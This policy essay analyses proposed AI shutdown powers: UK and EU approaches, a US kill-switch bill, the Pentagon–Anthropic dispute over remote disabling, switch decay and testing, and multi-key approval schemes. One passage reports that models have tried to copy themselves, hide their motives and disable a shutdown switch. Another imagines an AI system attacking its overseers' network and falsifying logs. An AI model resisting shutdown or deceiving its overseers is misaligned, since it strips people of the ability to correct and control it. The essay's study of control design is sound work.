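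The peers had called the power a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*), but the government rejected it on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). The reason, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if it remained available, or if someone developed it, elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about AI risks, found the decision understandable. One country couldn't make such a switch work without the cooperation of AI providers and the infrastructure they use, according to *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, a report in the Slovenian magazine Monitor.

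The objection is sound for a model that runs abroad, since an order from London could cut off British users but leave the attacker's copy running. The objection is weaker for machines in Britain. If an agent in a data centre near London were attacking hospitals, it would matter a great deal whether someone could lawfully stop it within the hour. Control AI's founder, Andrea Miotti, made this argument when he wrote on X that Britain isn't sovereign over AI if it can't "pull the plug" on threats within its own territory.

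The government has since moved towards inspection. On 19 October it proposed its own amendment to the bill to help officials understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Detailed rules and a consultation with industry would come later. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), a principle that will probably lead the government back to the question of shutdown powers.

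### The European Union's power to recall

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already empowers the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

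A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the largest American daily fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Act doesn't require providers of general-purpose models to build a shutdown mechanism beforehand. This matters little for a model on the provider's own machines, but if the Commission requested the recall of a model whose weights are public, there might be nobody who could carry it out. For high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, the Act does require that the people overseeing the system be able to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Those rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone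 them.

National authorities can also order an operator to withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, and may allow up to 15 working days to comply. Such deadlines come from product safety law, and they suit a faulty hiring tool much better than an agent that is breaking into computers.

### Should Congress pass the duty without the order power?

Congress could require companies to maintain a shutdown ability but let them decide whether to use it. Lieu's press release cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The release describes support for the capability itself, so the poll is weak evidence of whether voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to control it.

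One reason to leave the decision with the company is that it can act faster. Its staff see the alerts first and can halt a job in seconds. The Secretary would have to learn of the incident, consult two other officials and make a formal determination. Since the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, the order might come two weeks after the company should have acted.

Linking the power to order a shutdown to the duty to report incidents may also make companies less candid. A report of a covered incident gives the Secretary grounds to order a shutdown, so a company unsure whether an incident is reportable has a reason to decide that it isn't. Without the power to order shutdowns, reporting would be less risky, and investors would have less to fear from a shutdown capability that only the company can use.

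The risk of political misuse comes mostly from the power to order a shutdown. A minister could threaten to use it to win a concession on something else, and the threat would be believable because "loss of control" is a broad term.

Vermeer, however, worries that a company with a working switch may not want to use it. An order would help the company justify a shutdown to customers and shareholders, although the bill doesn't expressly protect it from their lawsuits. The possibility of an order might also lead a reluctant company to act sooner on its own.

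The bill's supporters add that the government already intervenes without a proper procedure. Lieu's office describes Commerce's use of export law in June as awkward. A published power with a proportionality requirement, a report to Congress and a court appeal would be better than another improvised letter. This is a strong argument for replacing the improvised powers, but the bill as drafted would only add to them.

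Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. He argues that developers that can stop their agents will release products sooner and win customers. If so, many would build the controls without a law, as OpenAI did with Control Room, and the legal duty to have them would matter mainly for developers that would otherwise neglect them.

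Some objections apply whatever Congress decides. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Requiring companies to maintain a switch would do little to stop such a model unless they also test the switch on models that resist. The DW report on the bill says it would still depend on the cooperation of companies that want to make a profit. Even under a shutdown order, the company's own engineers would be the ones to stop the model.

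In the earlier worked example of option value, early building brought an expected gain of 25 if somebody always acted on a good warning, and misuse had a 2% probability and would do 500 in harm. Suppose that 1.5 of those two percentage points come from the order power, which therefore adds 7.5 in expected harm. To justify that harm, the power must bring about a stop that nobody would otherwise have made in time in more than 30% of all real emergencies. If the possible loss from an emergency were ten times as large and the harm from misuse stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 3%.

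People who trust developers to stop their own models should prefer a law that only requires developers to be able to shut down their models, unless they think the stakes are enormous. Those who expect developers to hesitate have a good reason to want officials to have the power to order a shutdown too, but only if they expect officials to act quickly and on good evidence.

Congress could also require the capability and let a judge order its use, roughly as CALEA and the wiretap laws do for telephone companies. In an emergency, the Secretary could order a short shutdown, perhaps 72 hours, while waiting for a judge to rule. This would be somewhat slower, but it would require an independent check before a long shutdown.

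Building a shutdown capability takes longer than writing a law that lets the government order its use, so if Congress can't agree on both, it has good reason to start by requiring large developers to build the capability. Opponents of the power to order shutdowns may still object, because once every large developer has the capability, a later Congress could add that power with a few lines of text.

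## Whether an unused power restricts nothing today

Supporters of a shutdown capability can answer fears about a later Congress by saying that a power nobody uses restricts nothing today. This answer depends on three premises:

1. Nobody behaves differently just because the power exists.
2. Its holders will use it only for its stated purpose.
3. It will work when they need it.

If an unused power restricted nothing today, as the first premise holds, it would be harmless for now. The other two premises matter because people accept the power in return for protection later. They give up more than they agreed to if the power spreads to other purposes, and they get no protection in return if it fails.

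### Foreign customers who fear a cut-off

The first premise is false for many European customers of American cloud companies. ITPro's *Microsoft says it’ll protect EU cloud customers from shutdown demands* reports that in April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its European cloud services, and to write that promise into its contracts. A board made up only of European nationals would oversee its data centres there. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called such an order unlikely, but the company was still changing its contracts and management because of a power nobody had used against it.

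The promise to go to court may do little to protect customers in the case they fear most. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm, pointed out that going to court helps only if the US government obeys the ruling.

Customers and governments have reacted too. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports a survey by the software company Proton in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services, and some ranked this above ransomware. Proton sells alternatives to American services, so it has an interest in that result. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's models offline, the European Union proposed a law that would sort cloud services into four tiers of sovereignty (Tech Times, *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud*, 2026). The order therefore can't have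 prompted the proposal. Stan (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage revives Europe’s tech sovereignty push, Politico says* that an outage of Microsoft's Outlook and Teams in November renewed calls to rely less on American technology.

A supporter of latent options could reply that these customers are worried about dependence, not about a switch, since the host of a service can already stop it. The November calls followed an outage, which supports this reply. But the reply doesn't apply to a remote switch in the customer's own machines, which would add a new way to access them.

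Fear of a cut-off can also weaken the power to impose one. *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (Frontier Research, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft expanded a product line for customers with this fear. The products let customers hold their own encryption keys and run cloud software and AI on local machines with no connection to Microsoft. Holding the keys stops Microsoft from reading customers' data, but Microsoft can still shut off a service it hosts. Software on disconnected machines can keep running after a cut-off, but this also means that AI run this way can't be halted remotely.

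In the worked example of option value, a mechanism built early prevented 60% of the loss from an emergency, and building it was not worthwhile if it prevented less than 50%. If a fifth of AI use moved out of the mechanism's reach and protection fell in proportion, it would prevent only 48%. Moderate efforts to avoid the mechanism could therefore cancel the benefit of building it, even if nobody ever used it.

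### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon ran Anthropic's Claude on systems that Anthropic could not reach, but still argued that the company might disable it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude models since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, designated the company a supply chain risk and barred the military and its contractors from using Claude in defence work.

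Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote a memo to justify the designation. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. On 17 March he told the court that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to do so. A government lawyer also said at a hearing that month that Anthropic might "manipulate the software" if it objected to what the military was doing (Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*).

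Anthropic (2026) answered in its appeal brief that once Claude is running in classified systems, the company has no access to it, can't see how the military uses it, and has no technical means to disable or change it. The company also told the district court that a deployed model doesn't change on its own, and that to alter it, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving.

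The government then changed its argument. In his second statement, a week after the first, Michael dropped the claim about a shutdown and discussed only the risk from new versions. A later filing said real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the question of a real-time kill switch and asked about the model's unpredictability, while the government's lawyer emphasised trust, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

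The courts disagreed about the designation, partly because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August the district court struck down his action under one of them and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld his action under the other by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that when Anthropic argued it had no kill switch, the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

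The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of whether it could shut down a deployed model, because the government stopped claiming that it could. The appeals court's point about updates is also sound. A customer can keep an old version running indefinitely, but it will soon be out of date. The Next Web's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A vendor can therefore influence a model it can no longer access, through what it trained into that version and what it puts into the next.

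It is harder to say whether the Pentagon acted because it feared a switch. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract, and the district court doubted that officials really believed they were dealing with a saboteur. If the court was right, the case is weak evidence that suspected switches change customers' behaviour. Worrying about such switches is still reasonable in general. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold technology is an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. HotAir's commentary *Who Controls the Kill Switch?* gives the example of Elon Musk's decision in 2022 not to activate his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack.

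A law requiring every copy of a model to have a remote shutdown switch would create the power the Pentagon said it feared. Legislators could avoid this by letting the military, or any customer with similarly sensitive systems, control the switch for its own copies. A regulator would then have to rely on that customer to shut them down.

### How a power spreads to other purposes

Function creep occurs when a power built for one purpose spreads to others. It often starts because reusing a mechanism is much cheaper than building one. Suppose a shutdown system costs $10 million to build and $1,000 to use. No official would build it to settle a $50,000 dispute, but once it exists, using it might cost less than hiring a lawyer. British energy suppliers had a similar incentive when they used remote meter switches to move indebted customers to prepayment.

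A long record of restraint is weak evidence that a power is narrow. Vague wording and emergency exceptions make it easier for a power to spread to new uses, and the laws that Hegseth used against Anthropic had both. Congress wrote them to keep sabotaged equipment out of government systems. Anthropic's brief says that legislators considering the 2018 law had in mind the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. To Anthropic's knowledge, no official had publicly used that law's designation power before. If so, its first public use, after more than seven years, was in a dispute over an American company's contract terms.

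Whether this was function creep depends partly on how one reads the law. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, and the district court held that this law was aimed at covert acts. The 2018 law covers "any person" and adds "manipulate", which the appeals court read as requiring no bad motive. On that reading, Hegseth used the law as Congress wrote it. The dissenting judge thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive and deceptive acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the ruling departs from the threats Congress had in mind. Even if the majority is right about the text, Hegseth's use of the law was far from the examples that persuaded legislators to pass it.

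The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had mostly bypassed the older law's procedural safeguards. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work and explain this to Congress. He stated the conclusion but didn't discuss any alternatives in the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the official in charge of intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract. A safeguard that officials can satisfy with a standard sentence probably won't slow them down much.

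An unused power can also serve as a threat. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke a different law to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused, but a smaller company might have given in, and the public would have had no official action to examine.

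The two precautions drawn from the British meters, separate authority for each purpose and no ability to target a single customer, would slow function creep. A published record of every use would also help, because it would make a small misuse harder to hide.

Courts can sometimes intervene quickly. A judge blocked the government's first measures against Anthropic on 26 March, 27 days after they began. But in April the appeals court, citing an active military conflict, refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law while it considered the case. Judges tend to defer to the government in emergencies, when officials are also most likely to use a shutdown power.

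### How an idle switch decays

A halt command that worked on the day of installation may not work five years later. Engineers move workloads to new clusters that the command doesn't reach. Signing keys expire, the people who understood the system change jobs, and the list of emergency contacts goes out of date. Nobody notices these faults in an unused command until a test or an emergency.

Suppose a switch develops a hidden fault once every five years on average, and each test finds and repairs any fault. The table shows how often the switch would be broken at a random moment, and the resulting expected gain in the worked example of option value. In that example, a switch that always worked brought a gain of 25, and construction and expected misuse together subtracted 20.

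| Testing | Chance that the switch is broken | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None for five years | 37% | 16 |
| Once a year | 9% | 23 |
| Once a month | 0.8% | 25 |

Without tests, the gain no longer covers the cost. The result could be worse than the table shows, because a developer that wrongly trusts its switch may take more risks. Yearly tests recover most of the loss. Monthly tests add about 2 more, so they are worthwhile only if the extra tests cost less than that.

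The cost of a drill depends mainly on how much it stops. Halting 10,000 research chips for half an hour costs $15,000 at $3 per chip-hour. A public service is much more expensive to stop. A company that earns $50 billion a year from its models takes in about $5.7 million an hour, and its customers might lose more. If the company tests the switch on 1% of its traffic, an hour-long drill puts about $57,000 of revenue at risk, or roughly $680,000 a year if it runs one every month.

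Small drills miss faults that appear only at full scale. OpenAI's circuit breaker, for example, stopped work as intended and then caused an outage when a backlog of changes ran all at once. A developer could combine frequent small drills with an occasional large one at a quiet hour, after warning its customers. The warning would make the staff's response less realistic, so the developer could test their response separately, with surprise alerts that don't stop anything.

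Customers also need to practise for a shutdown, and McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to have a plan for one. The article also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from September that would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on controlling AI agents. That guidance would be a sensible place for a testing schedule.

Drills create a conflict between the first and third premises. A switch that never interrupts anybody will probably stop working, and keeping it reliable requires drills that interrupt some users now. Supporters would do better to admit that the power imposes a small ongoing burden than to say it restricts nothing.

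### Limits on the people who hold the power

Public disclosure mainly supports the first premise, because it lets customers plan around a power and its limits instead of guessing about them. Disclosure persuades customers only if they can check it. Anthropic's denial was somewhat credible because the Pentagon held its own copy of the model and could test each new version. A similar denial from the host of a cloud service would be less credible because the customer could not confirm it. But disclosure also shows attackers where to look and confirms the fears of customers who dislike any foreign control.

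Narrow triggers best support the second premise. The two laws in the Anthropic case show how much can depend on a few words, and "loss of control" in the AI Kill Switch Act can be read at least as broadly as "manipulate". But a trigger written to fit the incidents known today may exclude a future emergency. One compromise would allow a short halt on a broad trigger and require specific evidence of danger to extend the halt.

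Expiry dates can apply to the power itself as well as to a single order. A law that lapses after five years gives legislators a chance to correct it, though they may renew it without much thought. Neither kind of expiry removes the equipment. If Congress let a chip-shutdown law expire, a later government could try to use the circuits under another law. Owners would have more protection if the signers could permanently disable the function when the law ended.

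Compensation gives officials a reason not to use the power casually. If a wrongful halt costs customers $20 million and the government has to repay them, the agency that ordered it will have to explain the expense. Investors and foreign customers would also have less to fear. But a small agency might hesitate to stop a real attack because it couldn't afford the bill, so the money should come from a central fund. Paying a negligent developer for its own losses would reward carelessness. A better rule would compensate customers and developers that were not at fault, then recover the money from any developer that was.

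Independent review is more useful before a long shutdown than after it. The appeals court excused the lack of advance notice to Anthropic because the company later received the Pentagon's reasons and failed to change Hegseth's mind. By then the company had spent months under the designation. In an AI shutdown, a reviewer who sees the technical evidence within two or three days could still prevent most of the harm from a mistaken one. The reviewer would need their own engineers, because a judge who can't assess the evidence will probably defer to the officials who supplied it.

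### Approval by three people out of five

Officials can also divide the power among several people, so that no single holder can use it. Suppose five people each hold a key and any three can order a shutdown. Each has a 5% chance of being compromised, which means that an attacker controls the key or its holder will approve an improper order. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least three are compromised is:

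10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three people out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. With a single holder, the chance would be 5%, about 43 times as high.

The same rule makes a genuine order more reliable, just as it kept the sealed log readable in the earlier example. If each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, the order fails about 0.9% of the time, against 10% with one holder. Changing the number of approvals needed improves one figure at the expense of the other:

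| Approvals needed | Chance of wrongful use | Chance that a genuine order fails |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 5% | 10% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

As with the log, these figures understate the risk because holders rarely fail independently. All five might use the same flawed signing software, for example. If there is a 1% chance of an event that compromises all of them, and each holder's total risk is still 5%, the chance of wrongful use rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the shared event. Similarly, if there is a 2% chance that a network failure cuts off all five, the chance that a genuine order fails rises from 0.9% to about 2.5%. If the holders always fail together, having five is no better than having one.

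In an AI emergency, the people who share the power to stop a system are more likely to fail together. The system may be attacking the network they use to reach each other. Even if they are all honest, they may approve a wrong order or reject a right one because they are looking at the same falsified logs. They should therefore have separate communication channels and sources of evidence, and should not all answer to the same government.

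Holders who are more independent are also more likely to disagree. If each has a 30% chance of being unreachable, undecided or opposed when a shutdown is needed, the order fails 16% of the time. Designers could reduce this risk by letting any two holders order a pause of a few hours and requiring three to extend it. This would make wrongful pauses more likely but keep them short.

After the Athens wiretaps, designers should also make sure that the system carrying out the order checks the three signatures itself.
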